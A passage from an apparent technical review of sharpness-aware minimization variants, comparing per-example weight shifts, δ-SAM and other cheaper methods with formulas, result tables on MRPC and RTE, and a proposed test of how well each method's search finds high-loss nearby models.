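The total arithmetic is similar, but graphics processors work fastest when they process many examples at once. In the SAMPa experiments, a batch of 64 images took 21.7 milliseconds and a batch of 128 took 22.7. Separate shifts lose this advantage because each example needs a different model. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021) report in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization with Dynamic Reweighting* that separate shifts for a batch of 16 take about seven times as long as their own faster method, which works out to roughly eight times as long as SAM. Computing the 16 shifted models side by side would also require 16 copies of the weights, or 224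 GB for a model with seven billion weights at two bytes each.

Their cheaper method, δ-SAM, keeps one shared shift but gives each example a weight in the ascent step. It adds a small random shift $r$ to the weights, subtracts the same shift, and compares the losses:

$$\frac{|\ell_i(w+r)+\ell_i(w-r)-2\ell_i(w)|}{\max\big(|\ell_i(w+r)-\ell_i(w-r)|,\,c\big)}.$$

The numerator measures curvature and the denominator measures slope, with a small constant $c$ to avoid division by zero. Examples whose gradients change quickly get more weight. The derivation assumes that each example's loss curves only along its own gradient, which is not true in the steep valley. δ-SAM took 18% longer than SAM on average.

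Zhou and colleagues measured the loss after separate shifts of length 0.05 as well as the accuracy. They fine-tuned language models on two small datasets, one on whether two sentences mean the same (MRPC) and one on whether one sentence follows from another (RTE). The accuracies are medians of five runs, in per cent:

| Training | MRPC, loss after shifts | MRPC, accuracy | RTE, loss after shifts | RTE, accuracy |
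|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.93 | 84.6 | 2.97 | 67.9 |
| SAM | 0.62 | 86.8 | 0.78 | 68.6 |
| δ-SAM | 0.59 | 87.5 | 0.75 | 69.3 |
| Separate shifts | 0.50 | 88.2 | 0.65 | 70.0 |

SAM alone achieves more than 90% of the loss reduction from separate shifts, with about an eighth of the computation. The losses are lower bounds, because Zhou and colleagues define the search as a single ascent step for each example. The comparison also favours training with separate shifts, because the test uses the same kind of adversary. Separate shifts do not produce one worst-case model for the whole batch.

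### Which cheaper methods still find bad models?

Test accuracy is a weak check on a search. As the earlier results with random shifts suggest, a method can improve accuracy while searching in poor directions. The evidence for the cheaper methods differs accordingly:

| Method | What it saves | Evidence besides accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AE-SAM | Second gradient on about half the updates | Size and variance of batch gradients |
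| SL-SAM | Gradients for inactive layers | Time and memory |
| Bi-LoRA | Second gradient and most of the stored shift | Loss along random directions |
| EMASAM | Second gradient | Number of gradients |
| SAMPa | Waiting time, using a second processor | Similarity to SAM's ascent gradient |
| δ-SAM | Separate shifts for each example | Loss after a separate ascent step for each example |

Only the δ-SAM experiments compare the loss that an adversary can cause after training, and they use small language models. The similarity test for SAMPa shows that it follows SAM closely, but doesn't measure how close either method comes to the highest loss in the ball. Bi-LoRA's maps use random directions, which can easily miss a steep direction.

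Testing the others properly would not take much compute. An experimenter could train one network with each method, then run the same 20-step search, at the same radius, around every finished model to see which methods leave fewer bad models nearby. A search over the full training set takes 20 passes through the data, a tenth of an ordinary 200-epoch training run, and a search on a few hundred examples takes far less. To find out whether an ascent step that uses less compute is itself a good search, the experimenter would also have to compare the loss it reaches with the loss the 20-step search reaches from the same weights, at several points during training.
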